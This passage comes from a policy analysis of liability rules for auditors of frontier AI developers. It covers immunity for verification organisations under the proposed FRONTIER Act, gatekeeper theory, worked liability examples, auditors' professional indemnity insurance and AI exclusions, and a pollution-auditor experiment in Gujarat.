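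The only exception to this immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. Injured people, or their representatives, would have to prove the misconduct and its effect by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. Recklessness does not meet the bill's definition of wilful misconduct, which comes from the federal statute that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and similar products. An IVO that gave one junior employee an afternoon to assess a model's biological risks might be reckless, but it would probably keep its immunity. By contrast, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced by Congress.wiki would have protected AI developers when professionals use their products, unless the developer was reckless.

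A company that lost a factory in the catastrophe could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied, because the exception does not cover property.

An IVO would also have a complete defence if it had followed its obligations under the bill and all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations. The defence would not protect an IVO that knowingly misrepresented something, because the bill prohibits that. It might protect an IVO that relied on an officially recommended test despite having reason to think the test was weak.

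Victims would have trouble starting a case. They could sue only in federal court, and they could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had dealt with any motion to dismiss. The public would see only a redacted report, and the papers that the IVO gave the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Victims would therefore have to describe deliberate misconduct convincingly before seeing the evidence for it. An insider could help them, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay cross-posted from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft.

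IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that the earlier draft already had a liability shield for IVOs. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office covers the ban on misrepresentation and the penalties for developers but leaves out the immunity for IVOs.

### Who would not be protected

The ordinary compliance auditor, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, gets no immunity. The bill preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, so state negligence law would still apply. If both kinds of auditor examined a developer shortly before a catastrophe, victims could sue the compliance auditor for overlooking a missing test, but not the IVO for wrongly judging all the safeguards adequate.

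Treating IVOs differently from other auditors could be justified, because an IVO has to make much harder judgements and the government has vetted it. But the difference would give accounting firms a reason to seek a licence just for the immunity. The immunity depends on whether the IVO assessed the model, so a licensed firm that did both jobs for one developer might claim immunity for both.

A subcontractor, such as a nonprofit that tests a model's biological capabilities for an IVO, would "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations, but the bill does not expressly give it the IVO's immunity. The immunity clause also does not mention the partner who signs the report. Victims who could not sue a large accounting firm acting as an IVO might therefore sue its small subcontractor, or the partner personally.

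The size of the disaster also matters, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. If a user made a toxin that killed 12 people and injured nobody else, a court might decide that no catastrophic risk had materialised and apply ordinary negligence law to the IVO, which would have been immune had the toxin killed 60. The sponsors probably did not intend IVOs to face more liability for smaller disasters, but the wording allows that reading.

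### What would discipline an IVO

The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report, but it sets no fine for doing so. Its civil penalties for violating the section on IVOs, up to $1 million a day, apply only to developers, whereas California's SB 1047 would have allowed penalties against auditors. General federal law makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something material, which would probably cover a false report to the Under Secretary. The main sanction for work that was merely careless or lenient would be losing the licence.

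King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects this sanction and competition to be enough. IVOs would build track records, and developers would avoid any known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might well see a thorough IVO as slow and expensive, so competition could reward less thorough ones.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes this objection at length. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for the agency that would rate them most favourably. He also doubts that licensing would solve the problem. To recognise a lenient IVO, the government would need the expertise to assess its technical judgements, and supporters of IVOs want private verifiers partly because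 the government lacks that expertise.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that the bill gives the Under Secretary's office no money and no power to investigate incidents. The missing investigative power is less serious for the supervision of IVOs, because the Under Secretary could demand their supporting papers and order further assessments. The lack of money is more worrying, because the office would need staff to read those papers.

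### The theory of gatekeepers

Legal scholars have argued since the 1980s about how to make private checkers do their jobs. Langenbucher traces much of the debate to Reinier Kraakman, who described how a "gatekeeper" can disrupt a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. The standard example is an auditor who refuses to sign a company's accounts.

Gatekeepers such as auditors have less to gain from misconduct than their clients do. A fraud might make a chief executive rich, but the auditor would earn only its fee and risk the reputation it relies on with all its other clients. The auditor has the most power where the law requires its approval, because the client cannot do without it.

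Concern for reputation does not always keep auditors honest. A firm, or a partner who depends on one client, may value that client's fees more than the firm's good name. Reputation also works only if outsiders can see that the gatekeeper failed, which is a particular problem for frontier AI because catastrophes are rare enough that a lax auditor could go ten years without an obvious failure. AI auditors also have less power than other gatekeepers to block a client's actions. Neither the Illinois auditor nor an IVO under the FRONTIER Act could stop a release by refusing to sign a favourable report, though an IVO could ask the Secretary of Commerce to step in if a catastrophe was imminent.

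Scholars disagree about how much liability auditors should face in addition to the risk to their reputation. John Coffee has stressed liability for negligence, supported by good governance and public oversight, though he has also proposed a modified form of strict liability. Under strict liability, an auditor pays for the harm even if the auditor was careful. Frank Partnoy favours a version that limits the amount the auditor pays. Supporters like strict liability because courts do not have to decide what a careful auditor would have done.

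Assaf Hamdani warned that auditors who cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones will charge everyone for the average risk, and that some honest companies may leave the market as a result. Frontier developers are unlikely to leave over an audit fee, but the safer ones could still pay higher fees because others are reckless.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor charges $3 million for an audit. A careless audit costs the auditor $1 million, and a careful one costs $2 million. The careless audit adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. Society would be better off if the auditor spent the extra $1 million.

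An auditor with $50 million in assets can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders, so its expected liability for carelessness is at most 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million. It therefore expects to make $1.5 million from a careless audit and $1 million from a careful one. Care would be more profitable only if the auditor had more than $100 million at stake.

An auditor that can pay in full faces an expected liability of $10 million if it is careless, which is far more than its fee. If courts can reliably recognise a careful audit, the auditor can still take the work, audit carefully, owe nothing and keep its $1 million profit. It would refuse only if careful work cost more than the fee or did not protect it from liability.

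The second possibility is realistic. Suppose a careful audit still leaves a 1% chance of the same catastrophe. If courts wrongly held the auditor liable in one in ten such cases, its expected liability would be $1 million, enough to wipe out its profit. Such mistakes are easy to imagine when a jury has just seen a disaster and nobody has agreed what a proper AI audit involves.

The best argument for protecting auditors is that liability is most likely to drive away the firms it would most effectively deter from doing poor work.

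These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much a careless audit would add to the risk. A small firm's partners might fear bankruptcy more than the $0.5 million suggests, because they would also lose their future income. But many victims would fail to prove their case, which would reduce any auditor's expected liability.

### Six ways to set an auditor's liability

The table applies six rules to the same example and shows the auditor's expected profit in millions of dollars, assuming that courts make no mistakes. The cap is $30 million, ten times the fee. Under proportionate liability, the auditor pays only its own share of the damage, here 20%. The safe harbour protects anyone who follows a published standard, which in this example is so weak that the careless audit meets it. The last row assumes that the government catches 30% of careless audits and revokes a licence worth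 $20 million to the auditor.

| Rule | $50 million auditor, careful | $50 million auditor, careless | Auditor able to pay in full, careful | Auditor able to pay in full, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −8 |
| Strict liability | 0.5 | 1 | −9 | −18 |
| Negligence with a cap | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Proportionate liability | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe harbour with a weak standard | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
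| Immunity with public oversight | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |

A negligence rule works well for auditors that can pay damages, as long as courts can tell careful work from careless work. One fair objection is that AI auditing has no settled standards to help courts do this. The objection is weaker for compliance audits, where a court may be able to tell from the logs that a test is missing, than for opinions on whether safeguards were adequate.

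**Strict liability** avoids the argument about standards, but the auditor that can pay damages would refuse the work at a $3 million fee. A fee above $12 million would make the work profitable for that careful auditor, and a company that spends billions on AI could afford it. But the auditor with only $50 million would still do the job carelessly for $3 million. Strict liability could therefore leave the market to the firms least able to pay damages, unless the law also required auditors to hold enough capital or insurance.

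Liability caps make an auditor's worst case predictable, which should bring in more firms. The cap in the example is far too low, because an auditor that saves $1 million by being careless adds only $0.3 million to its expected liability. A cap above $100 million would restore the incentive to be careful for an auditor with that much to lose. Victims would still receive no compensation above the cap, though they lose little if the auditor could not have paid more anyway.

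Germany's approach is more selective. After the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose accounts were fraudulent, Germany raised the caps on auditors' liability to the companies that hire them and removed the caps for gross negligence. Langenbucher notes that the reform gave investors no new right to sue.

**Proportionate liability** stops a solvent auditor from having to pay a bankrupt developer's share. In the example, a 20% share still makes care worthwhile for the auditor that can pay, but a share below 10% would not. A jury could easily choose a share that small, since the developer built the model and the auditor only checked it. If the developer went bankrupt, its victims would bear whatever neither company paid. Illinois already applies proportionate liability to most damages for defendants who are less than 25% at fault.

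With a **safe harbour**, an auditor would know in advance what it had to do to avoid liability, and the profession would have more reason to write standards. But auditors might do only what the standard required. Weil makes the same criticism of SB 813, the failed California bill that would have protected certified developers. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them.

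The law could count compliance with a standard in a defendant's favour without treating it as conclusive. Connecticut's pilot takes this approach for companies certified by an IVO. According to Weil, certification will help them in court but not shield them completely. A similar rule could presume that an auditor who followed a recognised standard was careful, but let a claimant show that the auditor ignored an obvious danger.

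Immunity with public oversight looks best in the table, because the government can revoke a licence without waiting for a catastrophe. The result is also unaffected by the auditor's wealth, although it depends on the two figures behind it. Suppose an IVO has two clients, assesses each twice a year and makes a $1 million profit from every assessment. Its profit over five years would be $20 million. If a careless assessment saved it $1 million, the Under Secretary would have to catch only one in 20 to make carelessness unprofitable.

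If an honest report would make one of the two clients leave, the IVO would lose $10 million over five years. The Under Secretary would then have to catch more than 55% of bad reports to make honest reporting more profitable, and an office with no budget of its own is unlikely to catch that many. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that only about five companies would need an IVO, so losing a client could easily cost this much.

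In the example, the threat of a lawsuit was worth only $0.5 million as a deterrent to the small IVO, so the FRONTIER Act's immunity would make little difference to its behaviour. Immunity would remove a much stronger reason for a Big Four firm to be careful, though without immunity the firm might never apply for a licence.

Congress could keep most of the benefit with a narrower clause that protects IVOs from claims for ordinary negligence but not recklessness, as the 2025 Senate bill did for developers, and adds a fine for knowing misstatements. This would still give careful firms some protection from a jury's hindsight, without protecting an IVO that barely looked at the evidence.

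### "AI Gatekeepers" and the case against strict liability

Langenbucher examines whether the liability theory developed for financial auditors suits those who check AI, and concludes that strict liability, already contested in finance, suits AI even less.

Langenbucher's main argument against strict liability for AI auditors is that they lack the settled concepts financial auditors work with, such as whether a company can stay in business for the coming year. AI auditors have to apply terms such as "fairness" and "explainability", which even specialists define differently, under laws that are new and often vague. Much of their work involves predictions, so some of their conclusions will be wrong however careful they are, and under strict liability they would pay for those errors too. Langenbucher expects this to make insurance expensive and to lead auditors to protect themselves by recommending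 more precautions than a client needs.

AI auditors also usually see only part of a product, but the public may read their certificate as approval of the whole. An auditor who had access only to the data for one question is not, in economic terms, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

Langenbucher would rely on transparency and governance instead. Auditors would publish their general methods and standards and give each client a certificate or score that did not reveal the client's secrets. Before starting work, they would have to meet accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. Companies would also need something like an audit committee, whose members could understand the auditor and take its concerns to the board.

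The breast implant scandal is an awkward precedent for this plan, because TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated notified body and still missed the industrial silicone. A defender of the plan could reasonably blame the rules of the time, which did not require unannounced visits. But that defence means accepting that the first rules for AI auditors will probably have gaps too, perhaps with much worse consequences.

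The argument also has less force for narrow compliance work, such as checking whether a developer ran the seven tests it promised, because that work depends little on contested concepts or predictions. A negligence rule would already excuse an auditor whose careful prediction turned out to be wrong, so the case against strict liability does not justify immunity. Langenbucher points out that the law that created the PCAOB also barred auditors from selling various consulting services to their clients, but did not fundamentally change their liability. Congress added public oversight without taking away the existing right to sue.

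### Making insurers check the developers

Weil, who is also a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their safety or hire specialists to do it. An insurer that was too lenient would charge too little and lose money when claims came in. Insurers could also require developers to fix problems to keep their cover. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, which requires much less knowledge of AI than judging IVOs.

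Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods and many other products. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but he thinks this works because the products usually endanger the people who buy them. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it.

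In the worked example, an insurer that had promised to cover the whole $1 billion would pay another $1 million for a careful audit, because the audit would reduce its expected claims by $10 million.

Weil argues that insurers could price such a policy despite the lack of data, since they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. They need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and they can charge more when a developer is hard to assess.

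A more serious difficulty is that no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes. Suppose that a careless audit adds a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is again $10 million, but an insurer with $5 billion would lose at most $0.5 million on average, the same as the small auditor with $50 million. Weil accepts this and does not claim that insurance alone would deal with extreme risks. He suggests that every frontier developer pay a share of the damage from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and that the government back losses beyond what insurers can cover. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

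He also argues that many of the same precautions reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. This is convincing for security against theft and for stopping AI agents from breaking out of a test environment, where small failures are common enough to produce claims. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer might go years without a claim of that kind and so have little reason to pay for a biologist.

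The plan also depends on courts holding developers liable. If victims usually could not prove that a model caused their injuries, the insurer would rarely pay and would have less reason to inspect. Weil and Arnold therefore said in their 2025 comments that insurance complements clear liability rules but does not replace them.

Weil suggests that Congress could link verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act. It would also have to rewrite the immunity clause. As drafted, the clause would prevent an insurer from recovering catastrophe losses from a careless IVO it had hired. If the insurer were itself the licensed IVO, the clause, read literally, might even protect it from a claim on its own policy.

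## Professional indemnity insurance for AI auditors

The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would give immunity only to licensed IVOs. Any other auditor that carelessly approves a frontier developer's safety work would have to pay damages from its own assets or its insurance. Professional indemnity insurance is the usual cover for such mistakes. An ordinary policy would probably cover a developer's claim that it had paid for a bad audit. It might well not cover claims by the families of people killed with a model's help, and a broad AI exclusion could remove cover for both kinds of claim.

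### How the cover works

Professional indemnity insurance pays the legal costs of defending a negligence claim as well as any damages or settlement, according to Reed Smith's *AI in the UK insurance market*.

Most of these policies are claims-made, meaning the policy in force when a claim is made covers it. With car insurance, the policy in force on the day of the crash usually pays, even if the injured person sues two years later. Claims-made cover suits insurers of professionals because a claim can come long after the mistake, as Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out. An insurer that had to cover every mistake made in 2028 might not know how much it owed until the late 2030s.

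Several other terms decide whether an auditor is covered:

- The **retroactive date** is a cut-off for old work. The policy does not cover mistakes made before it.
- The **limit per claim** is the most the insurer will pay for one claim, and the **aggregate limit** is the most it will pay for all claims in the policy year.
- **Defence costs** are the bills for lawyers and expert witnesses. Some insurers pay them on top of the limit, while others deduct them from it.
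- **Run-off cover** (often called tail cover in the US) pays for claims that arrive after a firm has closed or stopped doing the work.
- A **known circumstances** exclusion removes cover for a problem that the auditor knew about before the policy began.

### An opinion in 2028 and a claim in 2031

Suppose an auditor signs an opinion in February 2028 that a developer followed its frontier AI framework. In June 2030 a user causes a disaster with one of the developer's models, and journalists report that the developer had skipped a safety test. The victims sue the auditor in March 2031. The auditor's policies run from January to December.

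The 2028 policy does not respond, although the auditor was paying for it when it made the mistake. The table shows what happens instead.

| What the auditor did | Policy that responds |
|---|---|
| Renewed every year with a retroactive date of January 2027, and had no reason to expect a claim before 2031 | 2031 |
| Told its insurer in 2030 that the disaster might lead to a claim | 2030 |
| Realised in 2030 that it might face a claim, but told nobody | Probably none |
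| Changed insurers in 2029 and accepted a retroactive date of January 2029 | None |
| Stopped auditing in 2029 and bought six years of run-off cover | The run-off policy |
| Stopped auditing in 2029 and bought one year of run-off cover | None |

An auditor can therefore lose cover for its work years after doing it. If its insurer adds an AI exclusion at the January 2031 renewal, that exclusion applies to the opinion from 2028. The auditor could avoid this by reporting the disaster in 2030, because the claim would then fall under the older wording. But the notice would have to describe a specific problem, and an insurer would probably reject one that said only that any of the auditor's opinions might lead to a claim.

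This makes it hard for an auditor to know what risk it is taking when it signs, because its cover may depend on a policy that nobody has written yet rather than on its current one.

### A $20 million limit and a $1 billion loss

Suppose the disaster did $1 billion of damage, and the policy covering the claims has limits of $10 million per claim and $20 million in aggregate, with defence costs counting towards both. Even if the insurer paid the full $20 million, it would cover only 2% of the loss. It might pay only half of that, because policies often treat lawsuits with a common cause as a single claim, and all of these lawsuits came from one opinion.

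The auditor might owe only part of the $1 billion. If a court found it 10% at fault and made it pay only its own share, it would owe $100 million. After $4 million in legal bills, the insurer would pay the victims at most $16 million, and the auditor would have to pay at least $84 million itself. If the lawsuits counted as one claim, the auditor would have to pay at least $94 million.

An auditor's share of the damages from a smaller disaster may fall within the limit but still not be covered. In the earlier example of a toxin that killed 12 people, the auditor's share was $6 million, which is within the limit, but the policy may not cover claims for deaths.

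### Deaths and injuries

Insurers generally expect professional indemnity policies to cover financial losses and general liability policies to cover injuries and property damage. AI Standard of Care, an anonymous website, says that errors and omissions policies for technology firms typically exclude injury and property damage, and that general liability policies often exclude professional services. The website is not a strong source, but the division between financial losses and physical harm is familiar.

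An AI auditor could have no insurance cover for a family's claim over a death, because its professional indemnity insurer could refuse to pay for a death and its general liability insurer could refuse to pay for an alleged mistake in an audit.

Cover depends on the exact wording of the exclusion. A policy that excludes claims "for" bodily injury would not cover the families' claim but might still cover a claim by the developer for the money it lost. A policy that excludes claims "arising out of" bodily injury might cover neither, if the developer was trying to recover what it had paid to the families. An auditor can ask for "contingent bodily injury" cover, which applies when a professional mistake leads indirectly to an injury. Negotiated policies are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI auditor has this cover.

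### New AI exclusions

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving AI unless some other exclusion applied. Insurers call this "silent AI", and it is ending, according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

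- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for a business's products and completed work.

As described, none of these exclusions is limited to AI that the policyholder built or used. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026), American courts read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only some causal connection. If a chatbot helped someone make a toxin, an insurer could argue that the victims' injuries arose out of generative AI, even though the auditor had only checked the developer's records. If the auditor's professional indemnity policy also excluded injury, CG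 40 47 could therefore leave the auditor without cover under either that policy or the general liability policy.

### The "absolute" exclusion

An exclusion written by the American insurer W.R. Berkley would be a bigger problem for auditors because it is intended partly for errors and omissions policies. Berkley also intended it for policies that protect directors and pension trustees, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Hopkins (2026) gives the full text of a similar exclusion in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to a forum of the Lloyd's insurance market in London.

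That wording excludes claims arising out of any "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity". A claim over an audit of a frontier developer would nearly always arise out of the developer's own work on AI, even though the audit itself may not count as use, deployment or development.

Another part of the exclusion applies even more directly to auditors. It covers the policyholder's "statements, disclosures, or representations concerning or relating to Artificial Intelligence". Its examples are mostly of what a company says about its own business, such as its plans for AI, so the drafters probably had shareholder claims in mind. But the list is not exhaustive, and an opinion that a developer followed its safety framework is plainly a statement relating to AI.

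An auditor could dispute this reading, because courts often interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. An organisation that only assesses AI could also argue that it cannot have agreed to pay for a policy that the exclusion made worthless. An accounting firm could not easily make this argument, because its policy would still cover its tax and bookkeeping work. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the new exclusions.

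Some AI exclusions are narrower. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) gives an example that applies only to the use of generative AI "by the insured". It would not affect an auditor who read the developer's test logs personally. If the auditor had a language model read 10,000 release records and the model missed a cancelled test, the exclusion might apply. An auditor whose policy had this exclusion would have to weigh the time saved by using AI against the cover that might be lost.

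### How common the exclusions are

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many policies contain AI exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these exclusions are spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use Verisk's forms. She expects most types of cover to have some version of an AI exclusion soon, though she thinks some insurers will hold back because they might lose customers.

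*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found most insurers still silent on AI, which leaves room for disputes over errors and omissions claims. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in narrow exclusions.

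AI auditors may find it easier to get cover from British insurers than from American ones. Some British insurers are starting to state that their policies cover AI, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. But explicit cover was still hard to find in June 2026, according to an Insurance Times (2026) report from a conference where Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association called AI "an insurable exposure".

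### Policies written for AI work

No insurer appears to have announced a policy written for people who assess AI. The closest is probably a professional indemnity wording for technology firms that Hiscox launched in 2025. *Hiscox adds affirmative AI cover to PI offering for technology firms* (Delaney, 2025) reports that the wording explicitly covers businesses that use AI in their daily work, build models for clients or advise on the use of AI tools.

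A consultant who recommends a chatbot to a law firm clearly fits that description, but an auditor who tells the public whether a developer controls catastrophic risks may not, because the auditor is giving an opinion for others to rely on rather than advising a client about tools. Before signing, the auditor would need a written answer from Hiscox on whether the work is covered.

Other products marketed as AI insurance, such as those from Armilla and Munich Re, mainly protect companies that build or use AI. Such a policy might help a developer pay more of its victims' losses, but it would not normally cover the auditor's negligence.

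### Why the risk is hard to price

Insurers usually set premiums based on past claims by similar customers. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, had no market claims data on AI, so in 2025 it surveyed its members' opinions. One scenario involved professionals who give clients bad advice because of an AI error, and 58% of the answers put the possible loss at the full policy limit. But no scenario drew more than 19 responses, so the 58% represents at most 11 people, and many respondents said the questions were hard to answer. Insurers know even less about audits of frontier developers, which have hardly begun.

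Suppose an auditor wants $20 million of cover and an insurer expects any claim to use all of it. If the chance of a claim is 0.1% a year, the insurer needs $20,000 a year to cover its expected losses. If the chance is 5%, it needs $1 million, a third of the fee for a $3 million audit. The insurer has little evidence for choosing between those probabilities, so it will probably charge something near $1 million or decline to offer cover.

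Losses could also hit many policies at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that approves thousands of defective products before anyone notices. AI auditors' losses could be linked in a similar way because auditors are likely to share methods and specialists. Suppose five auditors rely on the same nonprofit's test for biological capabilities, and the test misses an important capability. An insurer that had sold each auditor $20 million of cover could face $100 million of claims in the same month. Even if it had estimated the average loss correctly, it would have to hold enough capital to pay those claims together, and charge for holding it.

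The unsettled standard of care adds to the difficulty. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, in an article on insuring generative AI, note that insurers designed errors and omissions policies around human error. Without settled standards for AI audits, an insurer would have to ask its own questions about how the auditor works. It could reasonably start with those Hopkins suggests for firms that use AI: who checks the output, what their qualifications are, and how the contract divides the risk.

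### Captive insurers and contractual caps

For decades, the international networks of large accounting firms have used captive insurers as well as the open market. A captive is an insurance company owned by the business or group of businesses it insures. The firms in the network pay premiums to the captive, which pays part of any large claim. The captive may buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for losses above a certain size. The law firm Fenwick suggests captives as one way for companies to fill gaps in their cover for AI.

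A captive insurer, owned by the accounting firms it covers, can insure an AI audit that commercial insurers would exclude, because the firms decide the policy wording. But the firms are still paying claims with their own money. A captive that collected $10 million a year in premiums and paid no claims would have about $100 million after ten years, a tenth of a $1 billion loss. If its reinsurers excluded AI audits, the captive would have to pay the whole claim itself. The firms rarely publish their captives' terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much a captive could pay for a claim over a single audit opinion.

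A large firm can also cap its liability in the engagement letter. If a developer pays $3 million for an audit and the cap is twice the fee, the developer can recover no more than $6 million for ordinary negligence. The cap does not limit claims by investors or injured people, because they never agreed to it.

A small nonprofit may have neither form of protection. A captive insurer needs capital, a regulator's approval and a steady flow of premiums, and a group of fifteen people is unlikely to manage these alone. Several evaluators could set one up together, but they might well incur losses at the same time because they test the same few models with similar methods.

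The nonprofit could ask for a cap on its liability, but a developer with billions in revenue can insist on its own contract. For an unpaid assessment, like those by METR and Transluce, a cap equal to the fee would leave the developer with nothing to recover, so the developer might refuse it. Some professional indemnity policies cover only services provided for a fee, so an evaluator that turned down payment to protect its independence could also be uninsured for that work.

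### Rules that require cover

Some professions and regulators make cover compulsory, but none of the main rules for frontier auditors does.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Professional bodies such as ICAEW | Member firms in public practice | Cover on at least the body's minimum terms |
| EU AI Act | Notified bodies for high-risk systems | "Appropriate" liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability |
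| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Insurance or an alternative in proportion to clients' revenue, including cover for injury |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators of frontier models | Nothing |
| Illinois audit clause | Auditors of frontier developers | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Compliance auditors and IVOs | Nothing in the clauses on either |

A professional body can address many of the gaps described above through minimum terms that set a minimum limit, require run-off cover and restrict the exclusions an insurer may add. Solicitors in England and Wales, for example, need six years of run-off cover when their firm closes. ACCA publishes guidance for accountants on retroactive dates and the limits they need for regulated work. But these bodies set their limits with ordinary clients in mind, and evaluators who are not members do not have to follow their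 terms.

The AI Act's requirement is looser because "appropriate" could mean almost anything. A law for frontier auditors that copied it might let them comply with a policy that excluded injuries, AI or both. A more useful rule would require cover for injury, no AI exclusion and a minimum period of run-off. But insurers might not sell such a policy at a price a nonprofit could afford. Auditors would then face a version of NetChoice's impossible choice, because the law would require insurance they could not get.

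Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, the Under Secretary could probably require IVOs to carry insurance, using a general power to make rules for the licensing system. IVOs would need less cover than other auditors because their immunity leaves victims only claims for wilful misconduct. But insurers generally refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, so victims who proved such a claim might be able to collect only from the IVO's own assets.

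Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to use AI exclusions. They also propose targeted legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices. That protection could make cover easier to buy, because insurers could more easily check whether an auditor followed a published list of practices than predict what a jury would consider reasonable care.

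Connecticut's pilot could show what cover insurers are willing to offer. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection commissioner decide the form of IVOs' applications, so the commissioner could ask for details of their insurance. The pilot covers harms including personal injury and property damage, which many errors and omissions policies exclude. An organisation that stopped verifying models when the pilot ends on 31 March 2031 would need run-off cover for any later claims.

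## Studies of auditor licensing and incentives in other industries

Other industries have tried most of the remedies proposed for AI auditors, including licences, public inspection, new ways of paying auditors and changes in their liability. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India. Most of the rest compares financial audits before and after a change in the law, which makes it harder to tell whether the law caused any difference.

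### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

On paper, the rules for auditors were stricter than those in the Illinois law. Members of each four-person team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and at least two needed a year's experience. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and could buy a report for as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

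In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. They moved a random half to the new system for two years and left the rest on the existing one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
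| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

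Engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment they also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

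The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting firms that were more honest.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behavior only where a bad report was likely to lead to a penalty.

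The new system changed four things at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately. A few very dirty plants account for part of the reduction in pollution, which shrinks from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Two years may also be too short to see whether the colleges would eventually have colluded with the auditors.

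The experiment still gives strong reason not to rely on qualifications alone. The auditors in Gujarat were certified under both systems, and many of them reported truthfully only when they no longer profited from false reports. A clause requiring "demonstrated competence" does not remove that incentive.

### Accounting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some people want to copy for AI auditors. Before then, American accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another.

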